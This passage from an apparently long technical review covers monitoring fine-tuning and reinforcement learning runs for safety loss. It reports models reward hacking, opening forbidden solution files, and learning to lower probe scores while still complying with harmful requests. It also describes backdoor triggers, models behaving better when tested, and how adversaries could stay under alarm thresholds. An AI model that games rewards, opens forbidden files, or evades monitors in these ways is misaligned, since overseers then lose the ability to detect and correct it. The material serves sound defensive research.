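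|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of the seven-dimensional drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor with seven directions missed four dangerous checkpoints and flagged five safe ones. Training loss missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints. Seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of them, so the choice of traits matters. Each trait's name is not very informative on its own, however, since honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together led to the same decisions as all seven, and honesty alone missed only 2.8%.

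These error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Cross-validation on the calibration data did not clearly favor the random forest over gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees. With gradient boosting, the monitor flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints in the test. Two of the test datasets also resemble the bad medical advice used for calibration. In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues withheld all harmful advice from the calibration data but added stories that endorsed reckless sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in advice runs. When they left out both the advice and the stories, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint from three of the four models. Those three models had few or no dangerous checkpoints left in their calibration data.

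### Harmful data or just more training

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor might only be detecting how much they have changed. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with pairs of runs on the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports. One run in each pair used first-person stories that endorsed reckless behaviour, and the other used safety-conscious stories written by GPT-4o. They repeated the pair on four models with three seeds each, for a total of 24 runs.

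Models trained on reckless stories gave misaligned answers between 7.4% and 26.4% of the time, while none trained on careful stories exceeded 0.5% on average. Yet careful stories moved Llama 72% as far along the seven directions as reckless ones did, and Qwen 65% as far. The pattern across the directions still distinguished the runs. The monitor's predicted rate of misalignment after careful stories was 21% of its prediction for the matching reckless run in Llama, and 39% in Qwen.

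Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed six of 96 dangerous ones and flagged two of 216 safe ones. The six it missed had rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, just above the threshold. These results are good evidence that the method detects something more specific than change. They also depend on the random forest. A linear model given the same seven numbers flagged every safe Mistral checkpoint, so all of Mistral's harmless runs would have set off the alarm.

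### How early the alarm sounds

Misalignment crossed the 6% threshold in 24 of the 36 test runs. The monitor raised an alarm before the crossing in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, though it was ten steps for Llama trained on risky financial advice. In most of these runs, the monitor gave no useful warning before misalignment became measurable in the answers.

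The behavioural measurement is too coarse to show exactly when the model crosses the threshold. If a model's true rate were exactly 6%, the rate in a sample of 72 answers would exceed the threshold a little over 40% of the time. A lead or lag of one checkpoint could therefore be due to chance.

The monitor's practical benefit is that it takes less work to run than the behavioural test. It needs one pass through each of 115 prompts, whereas the behavioural test requires 72 written answers of up to 600 tokens and two judgements of each answer. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide which checkpoints to test.

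### From checkpoints to whole runs

A 2% error rate per checkpoint is not a 2% false-alarm rate per run. Each run had 13 checkpoints. If the errors were independent, the share of healthy runs with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%.

Successive checkpoints share most of their weights, and the monitor uses the same prompts every time, so the errors are probably not independent. A provider therefore cannot work out from a 2% false-alarm rate at each checkpoint what share of healthy runs will be flagged at least once. The share could be as low as 2%, if the same runs are flagged every time, or as high as 26%, if no run is flagged twice.

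The test results look better than 23%. The monitor flagged none of the 156 checkpoints from the 12 runs that stayed healthy. In the other 24 runs, it flagged five of the 95 safe checkpoints that came before their rates crossed the threshold, or about 5%. Those five false positives may have been early warnings. The overall figure of 2% averages over these two different situations.

Twelve runs without an alarm are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If 22% of healthy runs set off the alarm, 12 in a row would avoid it about 5% of the time. All 12 also used the number sequences, which moved the activations only a little. The careful sports stories were a harder test, and none of the 12 runs that used them ended above the threshold.

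Requiring two flags in a row would reduce the calculated 23% to about 0.5% but add ten steps of delay. The 0.5% figure also assumes independent errors, but a run whose predictions are slightly too high is likely to be flagged repeatedly. The m/A bound doesn't help either, because nobody knows in advance how high the prediction can go in a healthy run. To claim a 5% run-level limit with 95% confidence, a provider would need the highest prediction from each of 59 comparable healthy runs.

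A provider could avoid that expense by responding to a flag with an extra refusal test, as it would to a spike in the gradient norm, instead of stopping the run. Errors in the activation monitor would then waste only some computation.

### Where the calibration fails

Nghiem and colleagues also applied the random forest to conditions that its calibration data didn't cover.

| New condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | After adjustment |
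|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% missed, 2.6% flagged |
| Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights | 100% | 0% | 16.4% missed, 0% flagged |
| Phi-4 with 14 billion weights | 0% | 7.4% | 0% missed, 5.9% flagged |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% | 0% missed, 100% flagged |

Under full fine-tuning, the drift reached its full size within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. The random forest underestimated misalignment but still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well. The adjustment in the table is a lower alarm threshold. Nghiem and colleagues chose it using the test results, so a provider should expect worse performance.

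**Larger models.** The monitor missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of the larger Qwen model, even though a smaller Qwen was among the calibration models. Refitting it to the larger model's own calibration runs restored most of its performance. The monitor worked on Phi-4 without refitting. One success and one failure give a provider no basis for predicting whether it will work on the next model.

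**A misaligned start.** The monitor misses misalignment that is present when a run starts, presumably because it measures change from that point. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint at the 6% threshold. At 22%, one of the better settings, it still missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. A provider could face this problem when a customer fine-tunes a model that an earlier run has damaged. Measuring change from the provider's original model might help.

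Longer training can cause false alarms. In 626-step runs on Alpaca, an alarm based only on the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints, although the models stayed safe. Nghiem and colleagues added a long harmless run to the calibration data and gave the monitor the step number. The monitor then flagged no Alpaca checkpoints in three models and 2.8% in the fourth, and still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

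Even rewording the prompts that define the seven directions affected the calibration. With paraphrases by GPT-4.1, the monitor separated safe and dangerous checkpoints almost as well as before, but at the same threshold it missed 8.8% of the dangerous ones instead of 1.8%.

### How fine-tuning spoils a probe

Another way to use activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as whether a request is harmful. A linear probe multiplies the activations by fixed weights, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are fitted to the model on which the probe was trained, so if fine-tuning rotates or shifts the activations, the probe may misclassify prompts even though the model still represents the property.

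Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them and tested them after the models had changed. Duan measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in 2%. About one probe in seven became unusable after fine-tuning, with an AUC below 0.70.

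The damage varied by task. After all the updates, including quantization, 57% of the probes for personal information had lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information to other directions without erasing it.

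Safety training can be particularly disruptive to frozen probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that refusal training affected them much more than quantization did. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait depends on the persona the model has adopted, so a probe built for the default assistant may become less reliable as the model drifts away from that role.

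A probe can also remain accurate while safety declines. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still represented which requests were harmful even as they stopped refusing them. A probe for harmful requests would have detected nothing wrong in those runs.

The AUC does not show whether an alarm threshold still works. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

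The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most between the base version of Mistral-7B and the version trained to follow instructions, from 1.0% to 15.1%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. After a later update to Mistral, the probe flagged fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts that it caught dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes needed attention.

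### What recalibration restores

Duan repaired probes by realignment. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the original probe works on them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Duan also did not check the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

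Shire and Kim fitted a general linear map in 27 cases, and the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all of them. With a map restricted to rotations, the rate was off by at least that much in 13 of 27 cases.

A simpler repair worked better. Shire and Kim passed 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. In all nine comparisons they repaired, the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts then averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair needs no new labels, but it cannot restore lost accuracy. After the update to the instruction-following Mistral, the repaired probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%.

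A provider could repeat this repair at every checkpoint for a probe that classifies prompts, because a harmless prompt stays harmless however the model changes. The repair would not work for a monitor such as the one with seven trait directions, because that monitor measures the model itself. Resetting its threshold until the current checkpoint looked normal would make any existing damage part of the baseline, and realigning the activations would remove some of the drift it is supposed to detect. To recalibrate this monitor, the provider has to use other runs whose safety it has measured from the model's answers.

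## Reinforcement learning runs and the onset of reward hacking

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model learns from its own graded answers, so the provider cannot inspect the training data before the run. If the model writes a bad answer that the grader scores highly, later batches will contain more answers like it. A run can therefore go wrong because of a shortcut the model found during training, even if nothing was wrong with the prompts.

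### A stream the model writes itself

Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and the update compares them. An answer with reward q gets the weight

a = (q − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 exploits a flaw in the grader and earns full marks, while the other 15 are honest attempts that fail. The exploit gets a weight of 3.9 and each honest attempt gets −0.26, so a single lucky find has a strong effect on the update.

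Chance also affects when a model finds a shortcut. If a model uses a shortcut in 1% of its answers, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one that uses it, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and found that generating more answers per prompt could make hacking start earlier. Hacking also took over at different steps in repeated runs with identical settings.

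A healthy reinforcement learning run has no fixed baseline, because the reward is supposed to rise and the length and style of the answers may change with it. If the prompts get harder during the run, the share of bad answers in the training batches can rise even though the model is no worse. An e-detector can handle dependent and drifting measurements, but only if the provider can state a limit that every healthy run stays within, such as "at most 2% of answers use a forbidden shortcut".

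Reinforcement learning already generates answers during training, so the monitor only has to judge them. But 16 answers to one prompt are less informative than answers to 16 prompts. A healthy model might use a shortcut on only one prompt in fifty, but use it in every answer to that prompt. Betting separately on all 16 answers would then produce an enormous false signal. If the provider draws the prompts at random, it can instead bet on the share of the 16 answers that use the shortcut, which is a single score between 0 and 1, in the same way as it bets on a harmfulness score.

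### When a shortcut is a safety problem

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it through the proxy gap,

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r* is the value that the developers actually care about for answer y to prompt x, and r̃ is the proxy reward that the grader gives. Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually means a better answer. Strong optimisation then leads the model towards unusual answers, on which the grader is less reliable. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

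Many hacks are only annoying, such as ending every answer with a blessing because the grader scores it highly. A hack counts as lost safety if the shortcut itself breaks a safety rule or could hurt someone, or if it spreads to behaviour that the provider's safety tolerance covers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such spread in Qwen3.5-9B, which was trained on number puzzles whose answers were in a file it was told not to open. Within ten updates, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100%. The trained model also opened a forbidden solutions file in 99% of chess puzzles, compared with 30% before training, although it had never trained on chess. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues cites evidence that shortcuts can generalise further, to deception and attempts to manipulate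 oversight.

### Dating the onset

Nobody can measure the true reward directly, so it is usually hard to tell when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by building the flaw into the grader. One judge model produced the clean reward by scoring each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. A second judge added a 0.5 bonus if the answer had a chosen feature, which was certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Hacking developed in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature.

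Wang and colleagues define onset as the point where the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards reaches one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers that visibly use the shortcut reaches another. The gap comes from the judges and the share from matching patterns in the text, so an error in one measurement cannot produce an onset date by itself. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest results as its range.

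| Run | Onset (range) | RHDA | General coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

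Reward hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and the timing was related to how well the shortcut fitted the real task. In the first 60 steps, the odds of containing self-praise were about half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones. For the three features that took hold earliest, the odds were about equal. Ordinary learning spreads a feature that good answers already tend to contain. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

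Hacking also spread at different speeds. Most shortcuts spread rapidly within 100 steps of the onset, but the format shortcut needed about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers. The format may have been hard for Qwen3-4B, which produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly. The onset of the format shortcut has a range of 142 steps, so its timing depends heavily on the chosen threshold.

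Some of these hacks lowered the model's performance. After training with the clean reward, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, below the 42.8 it had before training. A provider of a medical assistant could reasonably call that drop a loss of safety.

### What the detectors found

The last three columns of the table show where different detectors placed the onset. RHDA is an agent built on a language model, with tools for searching and analysing a training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not to the clean reward or the name of the rewarded feature. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut and narrows down when that shortcut appeared. Claude Code, the general coding agent in the table, used the same language model without RHDA's specialised tools. The fixed monitor used the same model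 to judge three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing steps.

RHDA's estimate was inside the range or within six steps of it in every run. The fixed monitor missed the onset in half of the runs and dated one almost 150 steps too early. Comparing answers over time seems to matter here, because a friendly closing phrase looks harmless until it appears in nearly every answer.

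RHDA searched the log after training had finished, so it could use late answers, where the shortcut was obvious, to work out what to look for in earlier ones. These dates therefore do not show how early a live alarm would have sounded, and the estimate of step 86 for an onset at step 91 is not a five-step warning. All six runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The two runs in which no hacking developed would have been a natural way to measure it.

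A live version could run the agent at intervals and pass any shortcut it proposes to a CUSUM. Only answers written after the proposal could count as evidence, because the agent chose the shortcut by looking at the earlier ones. Suppose a healthy run uses the shortcut in at most 5% of answers, a hacking run uses it in 20%, and the monitor judges one answer to each of 16 random prompts at every step. With false alarms limited to 1% of 500-step runs, the CUSUM would need about 77 answers, or five steps, to detect the hacking. Counting a known shortcut is quick, so identifying it would probably cause most of the delay. If the agent can propose several shortcuts, their combined false alarms must stay within the 1% limit.

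### Forecasting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues tried to predict the onset without starting the run. They defined it as the first step at which at least half of the answers hack. Their simulator, SimHack, does not model the weights. For each training prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step it draws answers from these probabilities and updates them by a rule of the form

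Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ),

where Sₜ holds the probabilities and Bₜ the answers just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β lets a hack on one prompt encourage hacking on others. SimHack learns both from a few real runs.

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used it to predict the onset of reward hacking in a 4-billion-weight model under eight training recipes. A recipe includes the starting model, the order of the prompts and settings such as the learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. SimHack's advantage almost disappeared for the earliest fifth of onsets, which are the most important for an alarm to anticipate. Its prediction loss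 for those onsets was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

The initial hacking rate alone predicted the onset poorly, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Prompt orders that the researchers designed and selected with SimHack delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders, so a forecast may be most useful for choosing a safer run.

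A forecast could also help a detector during the run by replacing the constant change probability in Shiryaev's Bayesian rule with one that varies over time. The false-alarm rate would then depend on the forecast being right. A safer option is to use the forecast to set the weights on the starting points in Saha and Ramdas's detectors. As long as the provider fixes the weights before the run, the false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the forecast is.

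In the running example of 40 checkpoints and a 1% limit on false alarms, a forecast that puts 80% of the probability on ten of the checkpoints lowers the threshold for a change starting at one of them from 4,000 to 1,250. It raises the threshold for a change starting at any other checkpoint to 15,000. With a correct forecast, the alarm would detect a rise in failures from 2% to 4% in about 18 checkpoints instead of 21, but it would detect a rise to 10% only about a quarter of a checkpoint sooner. A wrong forecast would delay detection by slightly more than a correct one speeds it up.

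The forecast would have to predict when hacking first exceeds the tolerance, which happens well before half of the answers hack. SimHack simulates the whole rise and could predict that point, but Deng and colleagues evaluated only the 50% onset. They also relied on a way to recognise each hack and on reference runs in which the model had found it, so the method can't predict a shortcut that nobody has seen.

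### Monitors under optimisation pressure

Subtracting a hacking monitor's score from the reward can work well. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzles, a penalty based on activations nearly eliminated use of the forbidden file, and the model ended up solving at least 96% of puzzles honestly. But training then favours anything that lowers the score, including changes that leave the bad behaviour in place. An alarm based on that score will probably not fire, because the score stays within its healthy range. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help detect the hacking.

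The risk depends on how the score enters training. Let c be the penalty that a monitor gives to answer y, and p(y) the probability that the model writes y. The gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

∇E[c] = E[c ∇log p(y)] + E[∇c].

When a provider trains against a probe's score, the update can have two parts. The first changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the score by changing the activations the model produces for the same answer. The update contains only the first part if the provider uses the score just as a reward. Letting gradients flow through the probe adds the second part, so training can lower the score without changing the answer.

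In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models directly against probes. With a frozen probe, the training loss went to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. Updating the probe after every step sharply reduced harmful compliance, though the models often gave disrupted or evasive answers instead of refusing. A similar method raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. Probes fitted from scratch to the trained models had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, almost the same as before training.

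This is good evidence that the information survived, but an alarm depends on the probe that the provider calibrated before the run. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and measured both the original probe and a new one. When gradients flowed through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while the new probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral-7B, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than safe ones. When the probe's score served only as a reward, the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86.

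In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found a similar contrast in coding runs with GPT-OSS-20B. They built an activation monitor before the model had learned to hack, then froze the monitor. After 360 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it flagged every hacked answer in a test set of 553, with 14 false alarms. In separate runs, they used the monitor in training for 720 steps and then passed the same 553 answers through the resulting models. The monitor still flagged nearly all of the hacked answers when it had been used as a reward, but none at its old threshold when it had been used as a direct penalty in the loss. One version of the penalised monitor could still rank individual hacking tokens above others almost perfectly. Shire and Kim's probes also kept their ranking while their threshold stopped working.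 Because these replays used old answers, they do not show whether the monitor would recognise new kinds of hacking.

Using the score only as a reward is not reliably safe either. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a penalty applied only through the reward also shifted what a probe measured, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training.

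### Keeping the alarm out of the reward

A provider who wants both a penalty and an alarm should therefore base them on different measurements. Moving the alarm's probe to another layer is not enough, because when Fel and colleagues applied their probe penalty at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. Measuring the model's answers to held-out prompts is safer, as long as the results never enter the reward or the loss.

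The judge of those answers should also differ from the grader, because the run trains the model to score well with the grader. Even a different judge may share the grader's biases. In Wang and colleagues' rubric experiments, the model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, while the model trained with the clean reward scored 8.5. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. An alarm based on Arena-Hard would have missed the damage, so some checks should use fixed rules or human labels.

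If the alarm uses activations, the provider can test it during the run by passing stored, labelled answers through the current checkpoint, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did after training. The test needs no new labels and shows whether the old threshold still catches known failures. If it doesn't, the provider can refit the probe and reset the threshold.

A provider can also make the alarm less reliable by rerunning a flawed recipe with new seeds until no alarm sounds. If the recipe always produces reward hacking and the alarm misses 10% of such runs, the provider has a 65% chance of accepting a bad model within ten attempts. After an alarm, the provider should fix the grader or the prompts before trying again, then check the new model with a test that it did not use to select the model.

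## Adversaries who know they are being monitored

A customer may be using a fine-tuning run to remove a model's refusals, or an outsider may have slipped bad examples into an honest customer's data. If they know the provider monitors the run, they can choose data whose effects the alarm is least likely to detect. But they usually can't change the training software, the probe prompts or the alarm's threshold.

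### Which guarantee survives

The limit on false alarms still holds against an adversary because it covers only healthy runs. In the running example, a run is healthy if the model fails on at most 2% of fresh probe prompts at every checkpoint. The limit applies to healthy runs whatever the customer intends, and once an attacker pushes the failure rate above 2%, an alarm is no longer false.

The ARL guarantee holds even against the adversary Shin and colleagues consider, who sees each measurement before deciding whether to start the change and what the change will be. The detection delay has no such guarantee, because it depends on how far the new measurements differ from healthy ones, and the adversary can choose that difference.

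An adversary could still cause false alarms by tampering with the measurements of a healthy model, such as by corrupting some of the judge's verdicts. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) gives a sequential test that remains valid even if the adversary adapts the tampering to earlier results. The tampering has to stay below half the distance between the healthy and degraded distributions. If the healthy model fails 2% of the time and the degraded model fails 10%, the adversary must corrupt less than 4% of verdicts. At 4%, the adversary could make both models appear to fail 6% of the time, so no test could tell them apart.

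### Changes too small to find quickly

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that if the change shrinks as the designer raises the average run length to false alarm (ARL), even the best detector's delay can grow in proportion to the ARL instead of its logarithm.

Whether such a small change does harm depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a CUSUM has an ARL of 4,000 checkpoints. By their formula, it would take around 1,850 checkpoints to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to about 2.04%. If a live model received 1,000 harmful requests per optimiser step, with ten steps per checkpoint, it would give about 8,200 extra harmful answers before detection, twice as many as for the rise to 4% considered earlier. But a model that stayed at 2% would give about 370,000 harmful answers over the same period, and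 a single run of 40 checkpoints would add fewer than 200.

The theorem is therefore more worrying for a service that updates a live model indefinitely than for a single run. For normally distributed measurements, Ramtin and colleagues show that the total shift before detection grows fastest when the size of the change is proportional to 1/√ARL. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) found the same for a continuous signal. The total then grows in proportion to √ARL, so making false alarms 100 times rarer allows ten times as much damage. This calculation assumes that every small shift is harmful, but a customer who wants a model that reliably helps with harmful requests gains nothing from a failure rate of 2.04%.

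In a single run, a moderate change is a bigger concern. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the alarm would probably not sound at any of the 40 checkpoints, and the released model would keep the higher rate. A customer could also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, making it slightly less safe each time. The provider can prevent these small declines from adding up unnoticed by applying the original model's 2% limit to every later run.

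The provider can recover a guarantee on delay by choosing the smallest change that matters. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes a likelihood-ratio test whose error limits hold against every adversary strategy if the possible distributions lie in known sets. The same idea works for a CUSUM designed for a failure rate of 5%. If the attacker keeps the rate at or above that level, each prompt adds at least 0.016 nats to the statistic on average, however the rate varies. With a threshold of 4,000, detection takes about 510 prompts on average, plus a little for overshoot. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who stays below 5% or keeps returning to healthy behaviour.

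### Harm that the probe set never brings out

A small rise in the average failure rate can also hide a severe failure that few probe prompts bring out. Suppose a model always complies with harmful requests under some condition, which a share r of the probe prompts meets, and otherwise fails 2% of the time. Its measured failure rate is

0.02(1 − r) + r.

If r is 1%, the rate is just under 3%, and detection takes about 3,900 prompts. If every prompt meets the condition, six are enough. If none does, the measurements have the same distribution before and after the change, so the KL divergence is zero and the delay has no limit. Lowering the threshold would then only produce more false alarms.

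An adversary can use a hidden trigger to keep harmful behavior from showing up on ordinary prompts. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 models with backdoors for *ToxScreen*, starting from six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. With the most effective refusal backdoor, OLMo-3-7B complied with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 64% with it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 0% and 40%. An alarm using ordinary prompts would have had almost nothing to detect in either model. Other backdoors were less well hidden. Gemma-3-12B complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so an ordinary refusal alarm could well have caught it.

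A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it creates the same problem, because no probe prompt then triggers the harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues think triggers that rely on a model's awareness of its situation are more dangerous than the simple ones in their benchmark.

Conditional harm can also arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, or on harmful examples that a prompt presented as acceptable. The models seemed safe on the usual test questions for emergent misalignment but gave misaligned answers when the prompts resembled the harmful part of the training data.

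| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Cue added to the questions | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | Answer as a Python string | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | Educational purpose | 7.1% |
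| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | A fishing trip instead of a road trip (one question) | 8.7% |

After a misaligned GPT-4o model was trained on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time when asked to answer as a Python string. At that rate, an alarm would need a very large number of prompts to detect the misalignment, even if every prompt asked for a Python string.

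### Choosing the probe prompts

Fresh prompts prevent a customer from preparing the model for a fixed test, and keeping the whole pool secret makes preparation even harder. Suppose a customer learns half the pool and ensures that the model still fails on only 2% of those prompts. If the failure rate on the other half rises to 10%, the overall rate rises only to 6%, and detection takes about 310 prompts instead of 100. The case for secrecy rests on calculations like this one, because neither Hughes and colleagues nor Dubiński and colleagues tested a customer who was trying to discover the prompts.

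Keeping the probe prompts secret does little against a hidden trigger, because an attacker only needs to know that the prompts are unlikely to contain it. Guessing the trigger is also difficult. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models still refused when a prompt contained a similar but different trigger, so a close guess would reveal nothing.

Hughes and colleagues searched systematically for the trigger by testing about 24,000 words and word fragments, including the real trigger, on about 150 prompts each. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Such a search requires about 3.6 million answers per model, while the running example has a budget of 2,000 for an entire run. A real provider also could not be sure that the trigger was among the candidates. Triggers based on a concept are easier to find. When Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B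 to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor.

The provider would do better to take the context for the probe prompts from the customer's own data, including its topics, system prompts and answer formats. Dubiński and colleagues report results that strongly support this for mixed data, though they tested finished models and not an alarm. This could also expose a trigger, since poisoned examples usually contain it. But random sampling would rarely pick up a trigger that appears in only a few of 100,000 examples, so the provider should sample unusual contexts more often than common ones.

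Changing the prompts can also change the failure rate of healthy models. The provider should therefore test the original model on the same prompts, and preferably some healthy fine-tuned models too. When Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar check, their educational cue produced almost no misaligned answers in models trained on secure code, so the cue alone did not cause the harm.

### Several unlike statistics

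An attacker who can keep one statistic within its healthy range may not be able to do the same for several. The provider can average the e-detectors for these statistics without losing the false-alarm guarantee. But ten statistics measured on the same ordinary prompts may all miss the same trigger, so the provider should compute some from the training data or the weights instead.

There is some evidence that a backdoor can affect measurements that don't include its trigger. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. Refusal backdoors lowered the scores, while backdoors that made the model negative about a topic or person raised them, so an alarm would have to detect both increases and decreases. It would also need a reference that doesn't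 depend on a clean version of the customer's data. The test doesn't reliably detect every kind of conditional harm, since GPT-4o's score did not fall after training on the poisonous fish recipes.

A statistic based on the weights can be computed without knowing the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token in a model's vocabulary, compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But when the attacker trained the model to keep this statistic low, the method found neither of the two triggers tested, at any strength of the countermeasure. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts was unchanged.

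This failure is less serious for a fine-tuning service whose customers supply only data, because the attacker controlled the training loss. Such customers would have to achieve the same effect indirectly, which Khilar did not test. Khilar also summarises proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those proofs don't directly cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data, and Kaneko argues that inspecting the weights can reveal such backdoors.

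### Limiting departure from the original model

The provider can also limit how far the fine-tuned model may depart from the original. If the KL divergence between their answers to a prompt is at most κ, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt can rise by at most

√(κ/2).

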